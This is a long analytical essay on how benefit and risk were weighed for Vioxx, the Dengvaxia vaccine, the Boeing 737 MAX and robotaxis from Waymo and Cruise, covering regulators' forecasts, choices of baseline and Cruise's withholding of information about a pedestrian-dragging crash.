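Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck, which is a reason for caution about his commentary with Psaty. The strongest evidence in the case is the memo and the letters, which were written at the time and concern deaths from all causes. Kronmal's later analysis of the full data found 21 deaths from heart disease on Vioxx and 6 on the placebo, but nobody at Merck had those final figures in 2001.

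### What changed in 2004

APPROVe, the trial that ended sales of Vioxx, tested whether the drug could stop growths in the colon from coming back. It gave 2,600 people with no history of cardiovascular disease either a placebo or 25 mg of Vioxx a day, half the VIGOR dose, as Karha and Topol describe. Forty-six people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on the placebo. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the rates as 1.5 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, with a clear difference only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. Just over three weeks earlier, it had faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them about the heart risks, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*.

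APPROVe undermined both earlier reassurances, because it did not involve naproxen and its participants did not have the heart disease that the VIGOR paper had singled out. In 2000, doctors could know that a high dose of Vioxx was riskier for the heart than naproxen. By late 2004, they knew that an ordinary dose was riskier than a placebo for people without known heart disease. *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that the Yale cardiologist Harlan Krumholz, who testified for patients, later pooled published and unpublished trials and concluded that the risk compared with a placebo was detectable as early as 2001.

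David Graham, an FDA safety official, estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and strokes in the United States. Even so, Krumholz told The Pharmaceutical Journal that Merck should have published all its data and kept selling the drug. The rheumatologist Alan Silman, who sat on VIGOR's safety committee, also thinks the withdrawal was a mistake. Many patients found that Vioxx worked well, and diclofenac, an older painkiller that European regulators later judged to carry a similar heart risk, stayed on sale with warnings.

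A restriction would have made sense because doubling the risk of a heart attack does more harm to patients whose risk is already high. Doubling a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 adds one heart attack per 1,000 patients a year, while doubling a risk of 10 in 1,000 adds ten. The stomach benefit also depends on a patient's starting risk, so the best candidates for Vioxx were people with a history of ulcers and a low risk of heart disease. Merck and the FDA could have steered the drug towards them from 2000, but the US label did not include the VIGOR findings until April 2002.

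In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, company spokesman Heinley (2006) denied any impropriety and cited the drug's benefit to patients for whom no other medicine had worked. But the records from 2000 and 2001 show staff disputing that Vioxx caused the heart attacks and deaths. They do not show managers arguing that fewer bleeds made up for more heart attacks. Krumholz, who read many of the company's internal emails, saw nobody who wanted to hurt people. "People believed in the drug," he said. If he is right, confidence in the benefit influenced staff before any weighing of benefit against harm, by making the evidence of harm look like chance or an effect of naproxen. That is plausible, but Merck also had a financial reason to interpret the evidence favorably, since Vioxx earned it about $11 billion.

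### Why the dengue vaccine could make dengue worse

Dengue comes in four types. Infection with one type gives lasting immunity to that type but only brief, partial protection against the others. A second infection, with a different type, carries the highest risk of severe illness. The leading explanation is *antibody-dependent enhancement*, in which antibodies from the first infection attach to the new virus without disabling it and help it enter cells. Third and fourth infections are usually milder.

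Dengvaxia contains weakened viruses designed to immunise against all four types of dengue. It strengthens existing immunity in children who have already had dengue, but in other children it seems to act as a first infection without symptoms, so their first infection from a mosquito behaves like a second one. The table above fits this account, since vaccinated children with no previous dengue had severe illness about as often as unvaccinated children who had already had it once.

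In the third year of Sanofi's trials, which enrolled more than 30,000 children, vaccinated children aged two to five were hospitalized with dengue more often than unvaccinated ones. Sanofi sought approval only for people aged nine and over, among whom it had seen no such increase. But the risk might have depended on past infection rather than age, since older children are more likely to have had dengue. Researchers could not separate the two explanations because the trials had taken blood before vaccination from only a small share of participants, a limitation that *Is new dengue vaccine efficacy data a relief or cause for concern?* also notes.

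WHO's vaccine advisers knew of that gap when they met in April 2016. Among children aged 9 to 16 known never to have had dengue, 7 of 382 vaccinated children and 4 of 204 unvaccinated ones were later hospitalized or severely ill with it. Those rates are nearly equal, but 11 cases are too few to rule out a large difference. The advisers said the data were too limited to exclude harm, and WHO asked Sanofi for more. In the meantime, the advisers recommended that countries consider the vaccine only where about 70% or more of the target age group had already had dengue, and not use it where fewer than half had.

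That rule addressed a risk to individuals by choosing places where the average outcome was good. It did not protect the 30% of children in an approved area who might never have had dengue. Two senior dengue researchers, Scott Halstead and Philip Russell, were more worried than WHO. They had seen signs of enhancement in the trial results and predicted a restriction nearly two years before it came, according to CIDRAP's *Sanofi restricts dengue vaccine but downplays antibody enhancement*.

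### The Philippine school programme and Sanofi's statement

The Philippines began vaccinating in April 2016, the same month the advisers met. The government planned to vaccinate almost 750,000 pupils in three regions where dengue was very common, and added a fourth region in 2017. About 830,000 children had received at least one dose by the time the new risk became public (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019, *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*).

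To make up for the missing blood samples, Sanofi used blood it had stored from all the participants a month after their last dose. A new test could distinguish antibodies left by a real infection from those produced by the vaccine. Sanofi (2017) announced on 29 November that people who had never had dengue could suffer more severe disease after vaccination, and that doctors should not vaccinate them. The statement also repeated that Dengvaxia prevented 93% of severe dengue in the approved age group. That figure combined people who had and had not been infected before, which hid differences between them. It also covered only the first 25 months, so it missed the extra cases that appeared among never-infected children in that age group from the third year.

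*Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (2018), an analysis funded by Sanofi, reports how many children aged 9 to 16 were hospitalized with dengue over five years. Among those who had had dengue before, 0.38% of the vaccinated and 1.88% of the unvaccinated were hospitalized. Among those who had not, the rates were 1.57% for the vaccinated and 1.09% for the unvaccinated. The increase in the second group was not statistically significant, although it was when the researchers included younger children. Waiting for a significant result in the approved age group would have delayed action on a harm that was expected from the biology and had already appeared in younger children.

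Sanofi handled this better than Merck did Vioxx. It did the study, published an unwelcome result and proposed the restriction itself, at an expected cost of about €100 million. The weakness was its earlier decision to sell the vaccine for use in healthy children before anyone knew how it affected those who had never had dengue. Scientists had long known that second dengue infections were more dangerous, and taking blood from every trial participant at the start would have answered the question sooner.

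### Testing before vaccination

In 2018 WHO's working group compared two ways of continuing to use the dengue vaccine. Countries could vaccinate everyone in places where at least 80% of nine-year-olds had been infected with dengue, or they could test each person and vaccinate only those with a past infection. The group preferred testing.

This is an incremental comparison in practice, because it asks what the test adds and loses, given that the vaccine already does more good than harm. A standard laboratory test correctly identified 91% of people who had had dengue and 98% of those who had not. Applying those figures to the rates in the first table, for a million children of whom 80% have had dengue, gives roughly this result over five years:

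| | Severe cases prevented | Severe cases caused | Net cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | 3,040 | 460 | 2,580 |
| Test first | 2,770 | 10 | 2,760 |

Compared with vaccinating everyone, testing children first avoids about 450 severe cases that the vaccine would have caused, but allows about 270 that the vaccine would have prevented. This modest advantage would disappear if the test missed more than about 15% of previously infected children, or if more than about 6% of families did not return for the second visit that the laboratory test requires. The case for testing is stronger where fewer children have had dengue.

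WHO had other reasons besides the count. It compared Dengvaxia with the rotavirus vaccine, which very rarely causes a dangerous bowel obstruction. Doctors can't predict which babies will have that reaction, so each baby runs a small risk in exchange for a larger benefit. With Dengvaxia, a blood test can show which children are likely to be worse off if vaccinated. WHO also found that few places would meet the 80% threshold. In the Philippines, vaccinating only in places that met it would have reached about 17% of nine-year-olds, while testing could have reached 67%.

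The working group acknowledged that waiting for a good rapid test would leave previously infected children unprotected, and that there is no accepted principle for deciding how many prevented cases justify one caused case. Sanofi's *Information on Dengvaxia® (Dengue Tetravalent Vaccine)* says that uptake has since remained extremely low because of the testing requirement. Sanofi has a commercial interest in making this claim, but a requirement that few clinics can meet does prevent benefits as well as harm.

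### The benefit that was lost, and the loss of trust

The Philippine programme probably did more good than harm. If four in five of the 830,000 children had already had dengue and all of them received the full three doses, then at the trial rates the vaccine would have prevented about 2,500 severe cases and caused about 380 over five years. These figures are rough because many children received only one or two doses. The government suspended the programme within days of Sanofi's statement. In 2019 the country had 414,535 dengue cases and 1,546 deaths, according to *Identification of prior dengue-naïve Dengvaxia recipients with an increased risk*.

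The scare may also have led to deaths from diseases other than dengue. A measles outbreak in early 2019 had caused more than 31,000 confirmed cases and 415 deaths by mid-April, and many people blamed parents' loss of confidence in vaccines after Dengvaxia. However, childhood vaccination had fallen from 88% to 74% over 10 to 15 years, so some of the decline probably came before the scare. Nobody can say how many of the 415 deaths the scare caused.

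The risk to public trust was foreseeable. WHO's advisers had warned in 2016 that the open question about never-infected children could undermine confidence in the programme. Defenders of mass vaccination can fairly say that the public reaction did more damage than the vaccine, but a full account of the benefits of vaccinating quickly would have had to subtract the loss of trust when parents found out later.

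Dengvaxia is also not a clear case of a benefit claim leading people to ignore a harm. WHO relied openly on the benefit to the population but also named the possible harm, limited the vaccine to certain areas and asked for the missing data. No suitable rapid test existed in 2016. WHO weighed the risk with too little evidence and got part of the answer wrong.

### How drug regulators weigh benefit and risk

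AI developers mostly judge the benefits and risks of their own models, whereas a drug company needs approval from an agency that does not sell the drug. The agency approves the drug for an *indication*, meaning a particular use in particular patients, normally with a set dose, rather than judging only whether it does more good than harm in total. In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx for osteoarthritis, short-term pain and period pain, with a lower maximum dose for osteoarthritis because patients take it for longer. A heart risk that might be acceptable in someone with severe arthritis and bleeding ulcers would not be in a healthy person with a sore knee.

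Regulators can therefore protect a subgroup without withdrawing the drug from everyone, by setting an age limit, warning doctors, forbidding use in some patients, or reserving the drug for people whom other treatments have failed. In 2005 European regulators placed new restrictions on the drugs in Vioxx's class that were still on sale, and suspended one of them. Australia's regulator told doctors not to give Dengvaxia to travellers from places without dengue because there was too little evidence that it would benefit them, according to TGA's *Product information AusPAR Dengvaxia* (2018). *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the recommendations of a US federal advisory committee, identifies the most important harm as severe or hospitalised dengue in children vaccinated because of a false positive test.

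Independence did not make regulators quick or well informed. European regulators reviewed Vioxx and similar drugs in 2003 and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but advised caution in patients with heart problems. *Failing the Public Health* blames the FDA as well as Merck for failing to act on warning signs. The agency had the VIGOR results for 22 months before the label changed, and it depended on Merck for its data. When the FDA asked about deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, Merck had already done the intention-to-treat analysis that would have answered the question, but did not send those data until 2003.

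## Predicting deaths across a fleet: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that a fault involved in the crash would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

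The difficulty with Vioxx and Dengvaxia was working out which patients would be hurt. Any MAX passenger could be hurt, and the FAA had to judge how much of a 30-year risk would fall in the few months before the repair.

### The software that pushed the nose down

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit in a different place, which tends to pitch the nose up when the aircraft is already climbing steeply. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose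 down for up to 10 seconds. Pilots could correct this with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they let go unless they also turned off the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. One of Boeing's main aims was to let pilots who already flew the 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training, which saved airlines money. In March 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff.

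After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to use an existing procedure for a "runaway" stabilizer, one that moves without a command. Neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft but removed the name. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the warnings pilots got when MCAS misfired differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that the directive's advice would therefore have slowed them down. Boeing described MCAS to its customers on 10 November, after many of them had asked.

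GM's engineers had mistakenly called their stalling cars an inconvenience, but Boeing's safety review board classed the 737 MAX fault as an airplane safety issue when it met on 15 November, after the crash. The classification appears in slides that the House Transportation Committee (2020) printed with a hearing record, although the slides had the mild title "Erroneous AoA (Angle of Attack) Data Results in High Crew Workload".

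### The FAA's risk assessment

When a safety problem turns up in aircraft already in service, the FAA estimates the danger with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). An analyst sets out the chain of events that leads from the fault to a crash, estimates how likely the steps are, and applies the result to all the flying the fleet will do. The assessment of 3 December 2018 used these main inputs:

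| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the fleet | 4,800 aircraft |
| Period | about 30 years |
| Crews who would respond wrongly, even with the directive | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths in each crash | everyone on board, plus 5 bystanders for every 100 occupants |

The prediction was 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, or about 190 deaths per crash. According to The Columbian, FAA guidelines require at least an airworthiness directive, a legally binding safety order, for any result above 0.02. The MAX's result of 15.4 was 770 times that threshold.

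So the FAA did not regard the fault as tolerable in the long run. It wanted new software, which it expected Boeing to have ready by July 2019. On 11 December the assessment went to a review board in Seattle. The board's form described the risk until the repair as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations". The FAA had issued its directive four weeks before the assessment and later said it had used the assessment to validate that decision, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

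### What the forecast implied for the months before the repair

The House committee converted the forecast into one fatal crash every two years for 30 years. That rate, which makes the decision to keep the plane flying look reckless, is for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Only about 350 were flying at the time, and on the FAA's assumptions a fleet of that size would have a fatal crash about once in 27 years.

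The FAA's figures imply one crash for every 9,350 years of flying by a single aircraft (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15.4). If 350 aircraft fly for the seven months the FAA was deciding about, they accumulate about 204 aircraft-years, which gives 0.02 expected crashes. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions about pilots.

| Crews who respond wrongly | Expected crashes, December to July | Chance of at least one crash | Expected deaths |
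|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.02 | 2% | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 20% | 41 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.1 | 66% | 207 |

This is an illustration and not the FAA's own calculation. It assumes a constant fleet, although Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes and had 387 in service by March. It also assumes that sensors fail at a steady rate and that crashes rise in proportion to pilots' mistakes. The first row still shows why keeping the MAX in the air could look reasonable to a competent official in December 2018. (Its 0.02 happens to match the FAA's guideline, but the guideline covers a fleet's whole life.)

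The FAA's numbers in the other rows imply about two false MCAS activations worldwide before July. The forecast was low only because pilots were expected to handle nearly all of them.

The Lion Air crash was already some evidence against that. The MAX had been in service for 17 months, and the fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft. If it grew steadily, it had flown roughly 170 aircraft-years, in which the FAA's rate would give only about a 2% chance of a crash. The FAA could fairly reply that the Lion Air crew had not had the directive. But the FAA's figures imply only about two false activations in that time, and at least one had killed everybody on board. One crash can't establish a rate, but it does suggest that for the FAA's rate to be right, the directive, which was a few pages long and did not name the system, had to make an enormous difference to how pilots behaved.

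The seven months allowed for the repair were also an assumption. In late November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the repair would take "maybe six weeks-ish", while the FAA was still allowing until July. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) eventually required the new software. The grounding after the second crash led to much closer scrutiny of the aircraft, without which a repair in mid-2019 might have been possible. But the risk and the number of new aircraft delivered both grow with every month of delay.

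### One crew in 100

The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS misfire in a simulator. He called the result "catastrophic", because on a real flight he could have lost the aircraft.

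Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of the test only in May 2020, while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff. He added that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. That is true, but the test raised the concern that they might intervene too late.

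A single slow response isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and the pilot was using MCAS before Boeing made it more powerful in 2016. But he was a professional test pilot in a simulator, whereas an airline crew would meet the fault without warning, close to the ground, with several alarms going off at once. The committee called the 99-in-100 figure a gross overestimate, which seems right, and cited a 2016 doctoral study that found startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities.

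How the FAA chose the figure is unclear. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had chosen one for a different assessment. He asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a particular failure, and their estimates varied hugely. He took an average, checked it against his own 35 years of experience with flight controls, and settled on 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative", and that a different choice could have changed the outcome significantly.

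Simulator sessions would have tested the assumption and probably made it more accurate, but Boeing had promised its customers that they would not need them. On 30 January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots moving to the MAX should learn about MCAS only by reading about it, the lowest level of training. Boeing wrote that the differences MCAS made did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, an FAA official agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that it met the rules, because reading alone is allowed only where a pilot could forget the material without endangering the flight.

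The committee's documents show that Boeing had wanted to avoid simulator training since the start of the programme. They do not prove that money was the reason for the January proposal. Boeing's staff may have believed what they wrote, although that belief also suited the company's interests.

### The FAA's defence and the committee's criticism

Dickson testified at a hearing in December 2019 that the FAA had believed its emergency directive was enough (AIAA, *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee*, 2019). FlightGlobal (2019) reported that he told CNBC the assessment was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing must repair MCAS. On that view, the figure of 15 crashes described what would happen if the FAA did nothing, and critics misread it as a prediction the FAA had accepted. Boeing said its own analysis had been consistent with the FAA's.

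This defence is better than it sounds. Regulators cannot ground every aircraft with a known fault. As the National Academies put it, "The only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service." The FAA had identified the cause, warned pilots and set a date for the repair, and it estimated that another crash before then was very unlikely.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the reliance on pilots more directly. Committee staff asked whether he had seen red flags in what the FAA learned after the Lion Air crash, including that MCAS depended on one sensor and that nobody had assessed the risks of its redesign. He said he had not, because "pilots are part of the system" and the cockpit's design assumed that they would step in.

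Boeing officials made the same argument to the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018, saying that MCAS and a trained pilot together made up the system. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots had not known MCAS was on the aircraft.

The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives. In February 2019, FAA officials had told him the Lion Air crash was a "one-off", two months after their colleagues had forecast more crashes. Bahrami, who gave that briefing, later said he was not familiar with the details of the forecast. The FAA refused to tell the committee who else knew of the forecast and did not hand over its internal messages about it.

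Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, told senators that people could argue over what Boeing and the FAA should have known before the first of the two accidents, but that there was "no excuse" after it (*Statement of Michael Stumo*, 2020). Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a blog post by an avionics engineer, is less critical of Boeing's original safety analysis. It found that Boeing had considered the hazards and stated its assumptions openly, but that the assumptions were wrong.

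### A good safety record and a missing benefit claim

In the documents found so far, no official at Boeing or the FAA cites lives saved as a reason to keep the MAX flying. The case therefore fails the benefit condition of the test for a net-benefit claim, though the record is incomplete without the FAA's unreleased messages. Someone could have argued, for instance, that cancelled flights would push travellers onto more dangerous roads. The case doesn't look much like the normalization of deviance either, since the FAA accepted the risk within weeks of a disaster.

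The closest thing to a benefit claim came years earlier, when Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX from parts of a newer rule on cockpit alerts. The rule required alerting systems to distinguish urgent problems from less urgent ones and to suppress inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. In its slides, Boeing noted that the 737's system had worked for more than 45 years and that over 75,000 pilots knew it, and concluded that the fleet's history did not indicate a need for change.

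Boeing also argued that pilots who switched between old and new 737s would be confused by two sets of alerts, which is a real drawback. But the record came from aircraft without MCAS, so it could not show how crews would cope when one bad sensor set off MCAS and several alarms together. The slides also listed about 75 high-speed takeoffs, in more than 90 million flights, that crews had wrongly abandoned because of warning lights.

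The overall safety record of air travel was just as unhelpful for judging the MAX. Even with the Ethiopian crash included, large airliners had one fatal accident for every 5.58 million flights in 2019, and deaths fell by more than half from the year before (Claims Journal, 2020).

### The National Academies review

In 2020 Congress ordered an independent review of the FAA's method. The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 assessment with the reviewers, so the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) could judge only the method in general. It made 13 recommendations. The most relevant to the MAX were that the FAA should:

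- set out how analysts should account for uncertainty in their inputs
- collect data on how flight crews, mechanics and cabin staff actually perform
- model failures more systematically, as the US nuclear regulator does
- have outsiders check the assessments, at least after serious incidents
- train more people to do them

The reviewers found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator who served on the panel, told The Columbian that the estimates "weren't plucked out of the air" but were not based on quantitative data.

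The recommendation on uncertainty would have mattered most in 2018. An analyst required to show results for a range of pilot error rates would have produced something like the table above, and the review board would have seen a chance of another crash ranging from 2% to well over half. The board might still have kept the MAX flying, but it would have had a reason to ask for simulator training or a halt to deliveries in the meantime.

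The FAA waited for data after the second crash as well. An engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at 13 times the FAA's standard, but nobody completed it, according to an inspector general's report quoted by Airlinerwatch (2023). Some engineers wanted to ground the MAX at once, but senior officials overruled them, AP (2023) reported. The officials said they needed better flight data first, and emails from those days support their account, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the crash. It has since agreed to document how it makes such decisions, as the inspector general recommended, according to HSToday.

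## Comparing machines with human drivers: Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

Companies that build self-driving cars routinely defend them by counting the lives they save, which no record shows anyone at Boeing or the FAA doing for the 737 MAX. The car companies have better evidence for this argument than most AI developers do. More than 40,000 people a year die on US roads, and driver error plays a part in most crashes. A car that made fewer mistakes would save many of those people. To say how many, a company needs a *baseline*, the alternative against which it measures its product's harm, which in this case is a human driver.

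### What waiting for better cars would cost

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND, estimated how many people would die while regulators waited for nearly perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their imagined futures:

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
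| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human | nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first future, the cars keep improving and are about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035. Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, largely because people take decades to replace their cars and, in the second future, they start 20 years later. Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the near term in most.

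Users of the model supply their own figures for how quickly people will buy the cars and how fast the cars will improve, because the model does not predict either (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). The researchers also assume that cars learn mainly by driving, so keeping them off the road slows their progress. Kalra thought the right time to allow the cars on the road was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a self-driving start-up at the time and said he had no influence on the work.

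This is a good argument against demanding perfection, and Waymo cites it for that purpose. It is much less relevant to fixing a particular fault in cars already on the road, which may take only weeks.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes they had than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from those figures.

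| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are rough. They allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exactly known. The top row is the least certain. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and it marks a case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Even if three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

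Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so it matters that outsiders get similar ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

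Waymo's cars hurt far fewer people on ordinary city streets than average drivers do, which is real evidence for the company's claim of net benefit. Waymo estimated in an earlier update, when its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, that they were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days.

### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

The size of the advantage depends on several choices that rarely make it into a press release.

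| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Which crashes count (first 7.1 million miles) | any injury: 80% fewer | reported to police: 55% fewer |
| Human injury crashes nobody reported | added in: 82% fewer | left out: 74% fewer |
| City (injury crashes) | San Francisco: 90% fewer | Los Angeles: 65% fewer |
| Age of the human-driven cars (injury claims) | all ages: 92% fewer | newest models: 90% fewer |

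The first row comes from an early Waymo study summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In the second, Waymo raises the human figure because about a third of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, while companies like Waymo must report all of theirs. This correction is fair, though it uses a national estimate that may not suit each city. The 74% is the result without it. The last row compares insurance claims, from a study Waymo worked on with the insurer Swiss Re, and counters the objection that Waymo does better only because its cars are newer.

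Waymo's estimated advantage over human drivers varies between cities mainly because human crash rates vary. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and fewer than 2 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate is about 0.6 in both. The estimates also depend on the method. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where it had little data. IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes, including those without injuries, and its researchers had to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They kept only 22% of 736 crashes from all companies. Waymo also adjusts the human rate towards the busier parts of a city, where its taxis spend most of their time.

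Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, so the results don't cover long freeway trips. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it has no good figures for how far sober, attentive drivers travel, which it would need to calculate their crash rate. If such drivers had half the average number of injury crashes per mile, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

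Some mistakes make the machines look worse. Nationally there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A critic who compares Waymo's crashed vehicles with the human figure for crashes makes Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo also counts crashes that other people cause. Its figures should therefore include both Waymos in a November 2026 crash in Phoenix. A speeding driver hit one that had stopped at an intersection and pushed it into the other, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

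None of these choices comes close to reversing the result for Waymo, but they could easily reverse it for the car in RAND's first scenario. A car with 10% fewer injury crashes than humans on the corrected baseline would appear to have 32% more on the uncorrected one.

### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

Nobody can yet tell from road data whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. If deaths happen at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So a company whose cars have driven N miles without a death can say, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 3/N.

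The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that.

Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars that included an empty, stationary Waymo, killing someone in another car. One death raises the upper bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N, which for Waymo is 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The data are also consistent with Waymo's cars being several times safer than human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

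Small advantages are much harder to detect. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a company whose cars caused 10% fewer deaths than humans would need about 22 billion miles of driving to show it, which would take more than a century at 4 million miles a week. RAND advises releasing cars once they are 10% safer, but a company could not establish that from deaths before release. It would have to rely on simulations and on injuries, which are far more common. Injuries are a sensible guide, but a machine could avoid most ordinary crashes and still do something terrible that a human driver would not.

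### Cruise and the pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In July 2023 it bought full-page newspaper advertisements that began "Humans are terrible drivers" and presented its cars as a way to save lives.

On 2 October a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car could not avoid hitting her. It then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise said the car had also failed to detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

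Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. After interviewing 88 people and reviewing more than 205,000 documents, the firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise said that the car had dragged the woman. Journalists saw a version that stopped before the Cruise car hit her.

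Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, among other failings. It also found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting early news reports that Cruise's car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident. The firm judged that Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" showed a basic misunderstanding of what regulators need to know (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

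The report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, has limits. The law firm worked for Cruise and GM, and did not interview any of the officials who said information had been withheld from them. It could not determine which video California's Department of Motor Vehicles saw, and concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise had left the dragging out of its written account to NHTSA, the road safety regulator. GM stopped funding the robotaxis a month after the agreement.

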